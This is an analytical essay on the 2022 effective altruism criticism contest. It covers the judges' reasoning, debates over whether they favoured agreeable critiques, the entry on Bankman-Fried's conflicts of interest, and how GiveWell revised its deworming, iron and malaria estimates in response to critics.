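Belfield argued from history that well-meaning experts can persuade their country to enter a dangerous race when its opponent isn't competing. In his first case, the atomic bomb, physicists such as Leo Szilárd urged the United States to build one because they feared that Germany would get there first. In its peak year, the American project cost 0.4% of national income. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a comparable programme. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not rule out that a nuclear reaction would ignite the atmosphere. Belfield thought it plausible that the scientists' efforts brought nuclear weapons into the world a decade early.

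The second case was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, worked 70-hour weeks on how to prevent a surprise attack. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, while the United States had about 40. Belfield estimated that the false alarm brought the missile build-up forward by around five years.

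Belfield feared that AI researchers would make the same mistake about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They might campaign for a crash programme because they believed that an unsafe opponent, most likely China, could build it first. At 0.4% of national income, such a programme would have cost the United States about $84 billion a year. If the opponent was not racing, the programme would mainly hasten a dangerous technology before anyone had made it safe. Belfield also thought the AI safety community resembled RAND, where people worked all hours because they believed they were saving the world. Ellsberg did not join the pension plan there because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield's three lessons were to check that there really is a race, to be careful when others insist on secrecy, and not to give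 up an expert's influence too easily.

The history supports the first lesson better than it supports a general suspicion of races. Belfield chose cases where the fear was mistaken, so they can't show how often such fears are wrong. He acknowledged errors in the other direction, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb, when it took four years after the war. In his first case, Roosevelt approved the atomic programme in October 1941, eight months before Hitler decided against one, so the scientists could not have known then that Germany would drop out. Belfield's advice is strongest for the period afterwards, when they could have tried harder to find out.

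The judges found the story compelling and liked that Belfield described a concrete route to catastrophe. They thought his suggestions for effective altruists were vague, and they were unsure how many people had already absorbed the lesson.

### What 170 entries had in common

Gavin Leech, who founded the research consultancy Arb Research, read 170 entries as a judge and reported dozens of new points among many familiar ones. He also published a list of recurring criticisms.

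He thought that almost all of the academic papers addressed effective altruism as it was around 2015. They overlooked its later turn to longtermism and its growing interest in changing institutions, and assumed that it still relied on published cost-effectiveness calculations as much as it once had. Some criticised only the philosopher Peter Singer's 2009 work, which argued that people in rich countries should give much more to the poor, and treated this as a criticism of the whole movement. This disappointed organisers who had hoped to hear from outside experts. An old criticism may still be correct, though, since many effective altruists still give to global health charities for roughly Singer's reasons.

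Another common type of suggestion would have made the movement more like everyone else. Some entrants argued, for example, that a mainstream cause should be one of its priorities, or was actually the largest factor in AI risk. Leech saw some merit in individual proposals but thought that adopting all of them would destroy the movement. Other entrants wanted to split it in two, with one part for present-day problems and one for the long-term future. Leech objected that each part would lose critics it needed. When one of these entrants asked him for a fuller rebuttal, he replied that talking and trading could solve the same problems with fewer drawbacks.

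Leech was also tired of essays about the movement's name, and of ordinary disagreements about priorities phrased angrily, as if anger gave them more weight. He thought the fairest complaint was that choosing between causes depends on difficult philosophical questions, and that effective altruists don't act as if they know how uncertain the answers are.

He offered three possible explanations for the repetition: the movement ignores its critics, the critics don't read one another, or there are only a few natural objections to make. He and others planned a public "bug tracker" to help distinguish these explanations and keep valid criticisms in view, which it could do by recording whether anyone had answered each objection. If most of the repeated objections already had good answers, the critics would be at fault; otherwise, the movement would be.

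Readers could not easily check Leech's account, because he removed his examples, saying it was mean to name people, and offered them only in private messages. He is also one judge with firm opinions about the movement. But he read far more of the entries than almost anyone else, and his finding matches what Alterman predicted in April.

### Why there was no second round

The contest does not seem to have run again, and the EA Forum log of tagged posts contains no announcement of a second round. A year or two later, a forum user asked in *Prizes for EA Red Teaming* whether there would be more such prizes, and said the contest had been an effective way to get helpful criticism. The user, who was not speaking for the organisers, understood that it had ended because FTX had funded it. This is plausible, since FTX went bankrupt within weeks of the results.

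Other funders could have afforded to replace FTX. Open Philanthropy spent more than $120,000 on its own contest the following year. But a general contest also needs judges. Judging 341 entries would take about 480 hours at Grunewald's guess of 1.4 hours each, and most of the panelists had other jobs. Criticism of a funder's own decisions is also more directly useful to that funder than essays about a whole movement. GiveWell was already running a contest for critiques of its own work when the winners were announced. Its communications associate, Miranda Kaplan, thanked the entrants who had reviewed GiveWell's work and invited them to submit the same critiques to its contest by 31 October.

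## Whether the judges favoured agreeable critiques

Mowshowitz thought the organisers of the 2022 contest wanted to hear how effective altruists could pursue their aims better, and didn't much want to hear that the aims were wrong. He based this on the impression the rules would leave on someone deciding what to write, and conceded that a literal reading of them often contradicted him. He didn't accuse the organisers of discouraging deeper criticism on purpose.

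### The case from the rules

Mowshowitz accepted the main test, whether an entry had changed a judge's mind, but objected to the seven virtues that the judges would also look for. He argued that if a virtue helps an essay change minds, judges already reward it through the main test. Scoring it separately can only help essays that have the virtue but change fewer minds. He compared the organisers to a teacher who takes marks off for the wrong margins when the point of the assignment is to argue well.

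Mowshowitz found the definition of "critical" especially odd. It called for a questioning stance, but most of it was reassurance that entrants could end up agreeing with whatever they had questioned. He would have required each entry to identify some way people should change their minds. He recognised that the organisers were trying to avoid the danger of exaggeration, but his requirement would have brought that danger back.

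Mowshowitz objected most to the word "constructive". Managers often silence people by telling them not to raise a problem unless they have a solution, and he thought the rules would have a similar effect. A red team's job is to find where a plan will fail, not to repair it. The rules did say that just pointing out a problem was fine and that suggesting a concrete improvement was "even better". But someone who thinks a programme should stop may have no improvement to suggest.

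The rules defined "important" as mattering for the movement's ability to do the most good. Mowshowitz pointed out that a critic might show that people could do more good outside the movement. A critic might also argue that "doing the most good" is the wrong way to think about what is good. Under a strict reading, neither criticism would count as important.

He objected least to "focused". He agreed that arguments improve when they deal with particular examples, and only wanted entrants to draw general lessons from those examples. The rules support his overall case better than he noticed. Vaintrob and colleagues wrote that they were likely to reward work on specific texts, choices or claims. They told newcomers that broad criticism was welcome, but that a focused critique from the newcomer's own field was especially likely to be novel. A philosopher with a general objection to effective altruism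 could reasonably have taken this advice as a reason to write something else.

The rules also suggested formats, such as checking facts, evaluating an organisation or translating existing criticism for effective altruists. Mowshowitz noticed that no format invited people to state a central disagreement of their own. He worried that translators would leave out whatever didn't fit the movement's assumptions, which might be the most valuable part.

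To show what he meant by the framework, he listed 21 things that he thought the contest took for granted. They included:

- Utilitarianism: the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, and other moral theories are at best mistakes.
- Quantification: people should concentrate on what they can see and measure.
- Evangelicalism: it is good to convert others and bring more resources into the movement.
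- Totalization: things outside the framework have no value.

He agreed with some of the list, for instance that helping two people is twice as good as helping one, and that human extinction would be extremely bad. He strongly disagreed with 13 of the 21 items and thought the movement took another four too far.

He mostly didn't explain why. He wrote that arguing the points properly would have taken a long time, and that he saw strong signs that nobody would reward it. One commenter thought it lazy to reject a principle such as selflessness without giving a reason. Others said that some items misdescribed the movement; one of these commenters had been pressured for eating meat, but only by a small minority. Because he left out most of his reasoning, readers can't tell how good his arguments were, and a contest that discourages good arguments against utilitarianism is worse than one that discourages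 weak ones.

Mowshowitz also criticised the contest for having only insiders as judges, which he noticed only after someone pointed it out on Twitter. He accepted that if the goal is to change effective altruists' minds, effective altruists have to say whether that has happened. In the comments, Moorhouse similarly argued that people who knew a part of the movement well could best tell which criticisms of it were underrated, and that having them as judges would show that the large organisations took the contest seriously. When another commenter asked how many panelists were longtermists, Leech replied that it mattered more how often they changed their minds and in response to what. I think Leech was right, but an entrant could look up where the judges worked more easily than how often they changed their minds.

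The panel gave Mowshowitz $1,000. He had set up a prediction market on whether he would win at least a second prize, and he did not. The judges liked his list of assumptions, in which Leech found only two errors. But they thought the essay was long and convoluted, and that it lacked concrete recommendations that many effective altruists would act on. So they marked him down partly for not being constructive, even though he had rewritten several of the criteria and finished with a list of changes. The award is weak evidence about bias, because every judge had a conflict of interest and $1,000 could have come from either a fair panel or a defensive one trying to look open-minded.

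### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued almost the opposite that summer. He thought effective altruists loved sweeping criticism of themselves but found specific criticism hard to take. He wrote that a careful post by a community leader typically got 25 to 50 upvotes on the EA Forum, while a post attacking development aid that relies on randomised trials got 389, the sixth most in the forum's history.

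He drew his explanation from psychiatry, his own profession. At the American Psychiatric Association's 2019 meeting, he found many sessions on the field's racism and other structural failings. He thought most psychiatrists would cheerfully agree with such charges, because the charges don't imply that any particular psychiatrist has done something wrong. But some will get angry if asked why they prescribe esketamine for depression instead of ordinary ketamine, the older mixture that contains it. The question implies that they may be failing their own patients and should learn about a different drug.

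Alexander then compared two critiques of effective altruism. One argued, among other things, that the movement was too individualistic and should learn from more communal ways of thinking. He could have predicted that conclusion, since hardly anyone publishes an essay arguing that people are less connected than we suppose. If true, it would not make anyone in particular look worse, and it was unclear what anyone should do about it.

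The other was Nuño Sempere's review of $200 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had made for criminal justice reform in the United States. Sempere built a rough model of what the grants had achieved and estimated that they had done less good than Open Philanthropy's grants for global health and development. Alexander couldn't have guessed this result in advance. It reflected badly on people he could name, and it clearly implied that Open Philanthropy should stop funding the programme. Open Philanthropy had already stopped, so the remaining lesson was to notice such problems sooner. The replies were polite, but Alexander thought the review had upset people. They argued about the calculations and about whether Sempere had been too hostile to particular people.

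Alexander thought specific criticisms could also help people who wanted the movement to rethink its foundations. Scientists abandoned Newton's theory of gravity because they had found specific errors, such as a discrepancy of about 40 arc-seconds per century in Mercury's orbit, not because the theory seemed inelegant. He suggested that a hundred reviews like Sempere's might reveal what was wrong with effective altruism more generally, whereas asking people for a new framework before anyone had one would mostly produce sermons.

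This is a good argument against vague criticism, but a foundational critique can be precise. Richard Pettigrew's entry challenged expected utility theory, the rule that people should choose the option with the best probability-weighted average outcome. He argued that accounting for risk aversion could change what longtermists should conclude about extinction. Leech called the essay troubling and gave it a 10% chance of changing his mind later. He reported that forum readers had initially voted it down, and assumed this was because they disliked the conclusion. If he was right, effective altruists can be uncomfortable with a foundational critique that is precise enough to threaten their beliefs.

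### What the winners can show

If Mowshowitz was right, foundational critiques should have won less often than narrower critiques of the same quality. Alexander's essay was about what effective altruists enjoy, so it applies to the choice of winners only if the judges rewarded critiques they enjoyed. In that case, sweeping critiques should have done well and critiques that embarrassed particular people should have done badly.

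Critiques of particular organisations won more than twice as much money as critiques of the movement's culture and practices. This seems to fit Mowshowitz's account better, but Alexander thought specific criticism was more useful. Judges who agreed with him and set aside their own enjoyment would have awarded the money in much the same way as judges who were avoiding foundational criticism.

Alex Bates won a prize for a detailed criticism of GiveWell's model, but he seemed impressed with GiveWell's work overall, and the judges weren't sure that any of its charity recommendations should change. This is the narrow and friendly kind of criticism that Mowshowitz expected to win. Yet the panel also gave $5,000 each to Sempere's review and to long, unflattering reviews of Animal Charity Evaluators and CEA, which was helping to run the contest. So the judges were willing to pay for criticism that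 could embarrass their colleagues, at least when it was about how well an organisation was doing its job.

The rules advised entrants not to question individuals' motives, but Sempere asked why Open Philanthropy had funded criminal justice reform at all. He was only partly satisfied by the answer and set out other possible reasons. At least one panelist thought this part was too speculative and insinuated more than the evidence warranted. Leech doubted that the explanations were true but admired Sempere's "nasty imagination". Others on the panel thought Sempere had neglected indirect effects of the reforms. He still won a prize, which suggests that the rule was not strict.

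A forum user later tried to count how many winners had criticised effective altruism itself. The user looked for criticism that a sceptical outsider might make, or that might lead an effective altruist to consider leaving. Going by the summaries, the user found four of the 31 winners: the essays by Tyler Alterman, Michael Nielsen, Abraham Rowe and Helen. Together they won $12,000, or 10% of the prize money.

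The count depends heavily on how broad the definition is, as the table shows. Rowe's essay was a list of critiques he wanted to read, and Helen's was partly advice for people who had become disillusioned, so neither was a direct attack on the movement's aims. The user left out Lukas Gloor, who rejected the idea that anything is good in itself. Xuan thought that taking Gloor seriously would strongly affect what people think doing good means. The table's two broader counts are rough classifications based on what each essay was about.

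| What counts as foundational | Winners | Money |
|---|---|---|
| The forum user's four | 4 (13%) | $12,000 (10%) |
| Also Gloor and Mowshowitz | 6 (19%) | $33,000 (28%) |
| Also Pettigrew, Côté and Steuwer, and Greenberg | 9 (29%) | $36,000 (30%) |

Even an agreed count of foundational winners couldn't establish bias without the number of foundational entries that lost. If 13% of the eligible entries were foundational and depth made no difference to an entry's chances, about four of the 31 winners would have been foundational, which is what the forum user found. At 20%, we would expect about six, but four or fewer would still happen by chance more than one time in five. At 30%, we would expect about nine, and four or fewer would happen only about 2% of the time.

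The EA Forum log of tagged posts allows a very crude estimate of the share of entries that were foundational. Of the four entries nearest the top of the log, two look foundational from their titles: one disputes that "doing good best" is the movement's ideal, and the other is about the philosopher Bernard Williams and the limits of impartiality. That gives an estimate of 50%, but a sample of four is compatible with anything from about 7% to 93%, and the latest entries may not be typical. Classifying all of the roughly 236 posts entered by tag would give a much better estimate and take about 12 hours, at three minutes each.

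Even if the entries were carefully classified, foundational ones might have won less often because they were worse. Leech's complaint that most of the academic papers attacked effective altruism as it was in 2015 gives some reason to think that many were. And if the rules put people off, as Mowshowitz feared, the essays they didn't write would be missing from the losing entries too. In a later comment on the results, one forum user said they had wanted to write a fundamental critique but weren't sure it would be welcome, and cited Mowshowitz. They also found the task overwhelming. Mowshowitz's warning may therefore have discouraged some of the criticism he wanted.

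### What the judges said about themselves

The organisers gave no panelist a veto, partly to protect divisive entries. This helps only if someone who likes the entry reads it. Suppose three of the 14 panelists would have championed an essay. If two panelists chosen at random scored it, there was a 60% chance that neither was one of the three. With four scorers the chance falls to 33%, but an essay had to do well with its first readers to get more scorers. Panelists could also recommend entries to each other, so the real odds may have been better.

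One panelist suspected that the entries which criticised the movement's foundations most deeply tended to have the least clear recommendations. Laying new foundations takes a lot of work, and working out what to do differently takes a lot more, so few essays manage both. If the panelist is right, even open-minded judges could have put foundational work at a disadvantage by following the criteria. For example, if judges added the scores, a foundational essay with 9 out of 10 for importance and 3 for practical advice would lose by 12 to 14 to a narrower essay with 6 and 8.

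The judges' published comments are consistent with this. They found Rowe's critiques, large parts of Helen's essay and many of Alterman's recommendations vague, and thought Nielsen's essay was weaker because he offered no alternative to effective altruism. They made similar complaints about some narrower winners, including Haydn Belfield's essay and the critique of CEA. Still, each of the forum user's four examples lost credit for a fault that Mowshowitz had said would count against foundational critics.

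Nielsen, a scientist and writer who is not an effective altruist, gave another reason why such criticism may have little effect. Effective altruists describe their project as using evidence and reason to do the most good. If a critic says that malaria nets are the wrong priority, effective altruists can reply that the critic is helping them find a better one. Nielsen called this "EA judo", and guessed that at least half of the outside criticism he had heard was open to it. He found it one of the movement's most attractive features, since a group that can absorb objections can improve. But he thought people could overuse it. Communists and libertarians have explained away failures by saying that nobody had properly tried their ideas. If effective altruists keep making the same kinds of mistake in practice, that is evidence against their principles too.

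The organisers reported that several panelists had used Nielsen's phrase since reading the essay. The phrase fairly describes what can happen in a contest whose rules define an important criticism as one that bears on the movement's ability to do good. Under that definition, any foundational critique that wins has helped the movement do what it was already trying to do. This is harmless if the judges then change what they are trying to do, but they can easily admire the critique and carry on as before.

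Leech thought fundamental criticism works too slowly for a contest to detect. In his account, a deep challenge barely moves you when you read it, but it makes you slightly more attentive the next time the problem comes up. After about three years, you have become a different person and forgotten the essay that started the change. He thought this partly explained why the winners might not look fundamental, and that the weakness of the judges was a smaller part of the explanation.

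Leech's favourite example was a 2012 debate between Oxford socialists and the staff of 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good. In a comment on the announcement by Vaintrob and colleagues, he said the socialists had the weaker case. But one of them, Mills, had complained that effective altruists neglected systemic change and looked for answers only where evidence was easy to find. Leech thought the movement had since shifted in Mills's direction on both points, and that these were the two biggest changes in its practice over the decade. Another commenter replied that the movement had then failed to admit that earlier critics were right. Leech agreed, but said that nobody had decided to make the shift, so nobody was clearly responsible for giving credit.

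The example shows that a losing critic can turn out to be right, but not that the criticism caused the shift. Leech himself said that the movement moved in Mills's direction "despite him". Leech's theory is convenient for a judge, since it explains why a panel might overlook the best work without being biased. But it suggests an easy check. Now that more than three years have passed since the results, someone could ask the panelists which entries they still think about and compare their answers with the prizes.

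Leech also admitted that he didn't quite understand some of the posts he picked, in a way that made him suspect they were fundamental. He named Hoffman and Wei Dai, neither of whom won a prize. Judges can hardly report that an argument changed their minds if they can't follow it, so foundational work may lose more often because judges don't understand it than because they are hostile to it.

But the contest sometimes changed judges' minds about things they had a personal stake in. Leech had been vegan for ten years when Elizabeth Van Nostrand's entry persuaded him that effective altruists had promoted veganism without being honest enough about the health risks, and had plausibly done some harm. He had also regarded complaints about the movement's aesthetics as incredibly shallow until he read Étienne Fortier-Dubois's essay on the subject.

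Xuan had doubted that the contest would attract thoughtful foundational critiques and was pleasantly surprised, particularly by the philosophy. But Xuan basically agreed with Mowshowitz about the rules, and thought that ideological criticism was the weakest category. Xuan felt the lack of well-informed socialist and anarchist critiques written in terms that effective altruists could appreciate. The most vocal online critics had not taken part, which didn't surprise Xuan. People who want effective altruism to disappear have little reason to improve it, and changing the judging could not have fixed that.

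Xuan would have framed the contest differently, and quoted Nielsen's idea of a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism, perhaps united by some other ideology. Nielsen wouldn't have been surprised if that panel had reached different conclusions. Paying two opponents $50 an hour to each read the same 60 entries, at 1.4 hours per entry, would have taken 168 hours and cost $8,400, or 7% of the prize money. The sample would have to include entries that the first panel had rejected early. Opponents would have biases of their own, and might reward an essay simply for being hostile, so their scores would be most useful for finding entries that the two panels disagreed about, which somebody could then reread carefully.

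### Near misses

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* is the losing entry that people most often defend. Its author explained why they had not become an effective altruist after encountering the movement's recruitment efforts. Leech drew three lessons from it: general-purpose recruitment alienates some of the people the movement most needs, recruiters should specialise, and untrained people shouldn't do outreach with their conclusion already decided. Another forum user said it had changed their mind more than any other post about building the movement, which was very close to the contest's official test.

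But *Bad Omens* accepted that effective altruists should recruit people and gave specific advice on doing it better, so it was not a foundational critique. If the judges had favoured criticism that was easy to accept, it should have been a strong candidate. Its narrow defeat looks more like the ordinary variation in judges' scores when each entry gets only a few.

Tsai's list of entries that deserved attention supports the same conclusion. Besides *Bad Omens*, it included an academic piece on the study of existential risk and a technical argument about how much problems vary in difficulty. Neither threatened the movement's basic aims, but the last entry on his list is harder to dismiss.

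### The entry about Bankman-Fried

*The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest* was an essay by a writer using the name Sven Rone. Its main example was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, whose money paid for the contest. The essay did not win a prize, and FTX collapsed weeks after the results.

Rone argued that a movement which depends on a few very rich donors has an incentive to adopt political and moral views that suit them. Bankman-Fried had promised to give his whole fortune to causes associated with effective altruism, and 80,000 Hours had covered him very favourably. Rone thought this was a conflict of interest, given Bankman-Fried's donations to the movement, and said readers should therefore be wary of what 80,000 Hours published about him, FTX and cryptocurrency. He said that friendship and prestige, as well as money, could distort judgement. His main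 complaint was that the movement had not identified or disclosed these conflicts.

Rone's summary did not allege fraud. A commenter on the contest results came closer, apparently while FTX was still in business, by asking whether some of Bankman-Fried's wealth came from fees on scams and money laundering in the cryptocurrency markets, and why effective altruists weren't more curious about it. The commenter allowed that there might be a perfectly good explanation. Neither Rone nor the commenter had predicted the fraud of which a jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023, after hearing that FTX customers' deposits had gone to his trading firm, Alameda Research.

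The judges turned down a warning that effective altruists were badly placed to judge Bankman-Fried, not a warning about his crime. That warning was correct, and effective altruists could have acted on it. Organisations could have disclosed his donations whenever they wrote about him, looked for other funders, or asked someone independent to examine his business. These steps might not have uncovered the fraud, since professional investors with much better access had missed it, but they might have left the movement less exposed when FTX failed. The damage to the movement's reputation was severe. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) quotes the writer Erik Hoel, who thought that if hardly anyone used the term "effective altruism" in ten years' time, Bankman-Fried would be the reason.

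Tsai explained his view of the essay before the collapse. He was unsure about including it in his list and disagreed with some of its claims, but he thought it identified an important risk in relying on so few sources of funding, one that went beyond Bankman-Fried and cryptocurrency. His assessment was sensible given the information available, and it shows that at least one judge took the essay seriously.

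The panel did award $1,000 to a more general essay on a related subject, Jan Kulveit's list of ways money can make things worse. The judges described it as relying on stylised examples. An essay that named the movement's most prominent donor won nothing, a difference Alexander's theory would predict. However, Sempere's review named Open Philanthropy, another of the movement's largest funders, and won five times as much as Kulveit's essay.

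A single loss is weak evidence that the panel was protecting its funder, because roughly nine in ten eligible entries lost. For example, if Rone's essay had a 30% chance of a prize from a fair panel and a 5% chance from a protective one, learning that it lost should raise a reader's confidence that the panel was protective from 50% to only 58%. The panelists' individual scores, and any notes explaining them, would be much more informative.

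The conflict of interest is easier to establish than its effect on the judging. Asking conflicted panelists to step aside works badly when an entry criticises the person paying for the prizes, because the whole contest depends on him. The organisers could have sent such entries to a judge with no connection to FTX or to anything it funded. On 17 November 2022, a commenter on the original announcement asked whether the contest had been reconsidered in light of the revelations about Bankman-Fried, but nobody replied.

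## What changed at the organisations that were criticised

The ultimate goal of the 2022 contest was to change practice. Such changes are easiest to find at GiveWell, which publishes its estimates and logs its revisions. An outsider can sometimes trace a criticism from a forum post to a number in a spreadsheet. The best example concerns deworming pills.

### How the deworming estimate came down

In mass deworming programmes, schoolchildren take cheap drugs that kill parasitic worms, usually without being tested for infection first. GiveWell thinks the main benefit is that the children earn more as adults. Its evidence comes mostly from a single trial in Kenya, whose researchers surveyed the participants about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. GiveWell averaged the results and assumed that the gain in income stayed constant for 40 years of working life.

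McGuire, Dupret and Plant (2022) of the Happier Lives Institute noticed in *Deworming and decay* that the gain seemed to shrink. On the pooled figures it was about 26% in the first survey, 20% in the second and 7% in the third, a fall of roughly 12% a year. They calculated that this would cut the total benefit by 60%. Nearly all of GiveWell's recommended deworming charities would then miss its "10x" funding bar, meaning ten times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor households.

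The yearly decline greatly reduces the lifetime gain. Suppose deworming raises someone's income by $100 in their first year of work. If the gain fades by 12% a year, it is $88 in the second year, $32 in the tenth and less than $1 in the fortieth. The table gives the lifetime totals with and without GiveWell's 4% annual discount on later benefits.

| First-year gain and what happens to it | 40-year total | Total after the 4% discount |
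|---|---|---|
| $100, constant | $4,000 | $2,060 |
| $100, falling 12% a year | $830 | $650 |
| $200, falling 12% a year | $1,660 | $1,300 |

With the discount applied to both, the fading $100 is worth 68% less than the constant $100. The institute got a lower headline figure because it compared an undiscounted fading benefit ($830 in this example) with GiveWell's discounted constant benefit ($2,060).

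Before publishing, the researchers spoke to GiveWell, whose staff already knew that the data pointed to a decline. The staff gave two reasons for ignoring it. They expected the benefit to last and thought the evidence against this was weak, and they had already cut the trial's result by 87% because it looked implausibly large. The second reason puzzled the researchers, who argued that an unrelated adjustment elsewhere in a calculation doesn't justify leaving an error uncorrected.

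Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, replied publicly in August 2022. He agreed that GiveWell had given the problem too little weight, but thought the institute had overstated it. The institute had started the decline from GiveWell's average, but if the gain fell over time, it must have been above that average in the early years, perhaps double. In the table, doubling the starting gain reduces the loss from 68% to 37%. Cohen also thought the apparent decline might be due to chance, because the three estimates were imprecise. Giving equal weight to a constant gain and a fading one would halve the loss again, to about 18%.

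He then explained why the 87% cut was related to the decline after all. GiveWell combines a study's result with what it expected beforehand, so it discounts surprising results more heavily. In his example, someone confidently expects an effect of about 0.5 and a study finds 10, which gives a combined estimate of about 1.1. If the study had found 5, the estimate would have been about 0.8, so halving the study's result lowers the estimate by only about a quarter.

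Cohen expected the final cut to be between 10% and 30%. He estimated that if GiveWell had made this cut in late 2019, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less for deworming, out of $55 million. McGuire later accepted the higher starting point and added a note to the critique saying so.

GiveWell made the change in April 2023. Cohen (2023), in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, adjusted each survey's result separately, reducing the larger early results most. The adjusted gains were 1.6%, 1.5% and 1.3%, a fall of about a fifth over ten years, compared with almost three-quarters in the raw figures. On GiveWell's scale, the lifetime benefit was 0.115 if the gain stayed constant and 0.093 if it faded. Cohen weighted the two equally, giving 0.104, about 10% less than before.

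McGuire called this a clear improvement but pointed out that the size of the cut depended heavily on judgement. Other choices of discounts and weights could have made it anything from zero to about 50%. He also found that GiveWell had misread one of the ten studies it used to decide whether such benefits usually fade. After Cohen corrected the mistake, three studies suggested a decline, two suggested an increase and five had mixed results. Cohen still assumed a constant benefit, and said that a deeper review was not a high priority for GiveWell's staff.

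The effect on grants was small. GiveWell's estimate for one programme in Lagos, Nigeria, fell from 9.9x to 8.9x, which took it below the bar, but most locations stayed on the same side of the bar. Since the final cut was at the bottom of Cohen's range, an earlier change would probably have moved closer to $2 million than $8 million. Moving $2 million from programmes at 8.9x to programmes at 10x would have done as much good as about $220,000 in extra grants at the bar, which is still a good result for a critique by three people.

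GiveWell agreed to change its estimate before the Happier Lives Institute received any prize for its critique. The 2022 contest was already open when the institute's researchers published the critique. Hope of a prize may have helped, but the institute was already replicating GiveWell's analysis for its own research on happiness. The contest gave the researchers an honourable mention, and according to the institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022* (2022), the judges counted Cohen's reply in the critique's favour. GiveWell later paid the institute $20,000 for prompting GiveWell to run its own contest.

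GiveWell's staff had already seen the decline before the critique. But they had explained their reasoning only in private, and when they had to defend it publicly, they abandoned part of it.

### What GiveWell did with 100 suggestions

GiveWell announced its Change Our Mind Contest a few weeks after Cohen's reply. It accepted only entries about its existing cost-effectiveness models, partly so that they could influence that year's grants. Arjmand explained that GiveWell vetted its allocations so heavily that a proposal for an entirely new approach was unlikely to affect them in the time left. She said later contests might be broader.

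Two of the 49 entries won $20,000 each: Noah Haber's criticism of how GiveWell handled uncertainty, and Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present's critique of its water chlorination analysis. Eight more entries won $5,000 each, on subjects including malaria nets, vitamin A, cash incentives for vaccination and the relative value of income and health. One of these was a review by Alex Bates that had already won money in the 2022 contest, so the second contest did not prompt all the criticism it rewarded.

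One researcher read every entry, found 100 separate suggestions and put them on a dashboard to track GiveWell's response to each. Some entrants proposed things GiveWell already did, because they had missed a calculation that was in another spreadsheet or had a confusing label. GiveWell took this as a sign that it published a lot of information without making it easy to follow. It expected the entries to shift some money between programmes, but not to change which charities it recommended.

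The dashboard doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders have to trace the suggestions through later announcements. Apart from the announcement of the winners, the log on the EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* page lists only two detailed responses from GiveWell by April 2024, one about iron and one about uncertainty.

GiveWell gave its first thoughts on the water entry when it announced the prizes. The entry recommended including a study by Haushofer and colleagues that had found a very large fall in deaths, but GiveWell refused because it considered the result implausible. It also defended its assumptions about the ages of the people saved, but conceded that it had failed to allow for falling disease rates in future years and that one calculation probably contained a small error. It said it already had a better, unpublished method for medical costs. It left open whether to replace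 its cap on plausible effects with a formal way of combining the evidence with prior expectations. Overall, it expected its estimate for one chlorination programme to change by 5% to 10%. GiveWell's log for 2023 covers a different set of spreadsheets, and it is unclear which of these changes it made.

Other changes were already under way before the contest. Several entrants thought GiveWell had miscounted the deaths that malaria nets prevent. GiveWell replied that they had found a weak point without identifying the actual problem, and that it had drafted a correction months earlier. In June 2023 it changed how it calculated malaria deaths, which raised its estimates for the Against Malaria Foundation's nets by 4% to 27%. This change looks like the correction it had already drafted, though GiveWell does not say so. At most, the entrants made it happen sooner, which GiveWell said such reports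 can do.

GiveWell responded much more fully to Akash Kulgod's entry on iron. The entry concerned Fortify Health, a charity that had received about $9.5 million from GiveWell. It adds iron to wheat flour in India to reduce anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood. GiveWell estimated that Kulgod's arguments implied the programme was about 4 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, rather than 9 times. His main point was that the standard definition of anaemia came from studies of mostly white people in Europe and North America. A 2021 study had proposed lower haemoglobin thresholds for young Indians, which would reduce the share counted as anaemic from 44% to 25%.

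GiveWell consulted three experts on iron and anaemia and rejected all of Kulgod's specific arguments. Martin (2023), in *A response to a Change Our Mind Contest entry on iron fortification*, reported one expert's view that the people in the 2021 study might not have been healthy. Its researchers had excluded anyone who reported an infection in the previous two weeks, but an infection can lower haemoglobin for longer than that. Martin added that a lower threshold might matter less than Kulgod supposed, because it would mostly remove mild cases, which make up nearly half of all anaemia in India but only 5% of the disability it causes.

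The second argument is stronger than the first, which relied heavily on one anonymous expert. Martin acknowledged that GiveWell might change its view if it read more of the research or spoke to the study's authors. GiveWell kept funding this kind of work. Its *Nutrition International* describes a September 2024 grant for adding iron to rice in two Indian states, at an estimated 11x. GiveWell later red teamed its own iron grants and, in *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Iron Grantmaking*, promised to report in 2026 on the issues this had raised. It is unclear what GiveWell has found since, or whether Kulgod's entry helped to prompt the exercise.

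GiveWell's routine work changed its estimates more than any critic did. GiveWell (2023) lists 43 changes for that year, most due to new data or to mistakes its own staff had noticed. It credits the Happier Lives Institute with the deworming adjustment, which lowered estimates by 10% to 12%. In August 2023, GiveWell stopped assuming that vaccination rates were the same throughout Nigeria, and its estimates for a charity that pays families to vaccinate infants fell by 13% to 91% in every state but one. Samantha Field and Yannish Naik had won $5,000 for criticising GiveWell's model of that charity. GiveWell cited vaccination surveys as the reason for the change, so Field and Naik's influence is hard to judge.

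### Bates, Haber and the case for uncertainty

GiveWell's model used a best guess for each input and produced one answer per charity. Bates rebuilt it using methods from health economics, giving each uncertain input a range of possible values. In this type of Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input and calculates the answer, producing a spread of answers for each charity.

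Using best guesses alone, Bates found that Sightsavers, Helen Keller International and the Against Malaria Foundation had the highest estimates, which were close to each other. When he included uncertainty, any charity in the model except GiveDirectly, which hands out cash, could have been the best. He concluded that GiveWell risked funding the wrong charities, though he thought the results supported its practice of not giving everything to the charity with the highest estimate.

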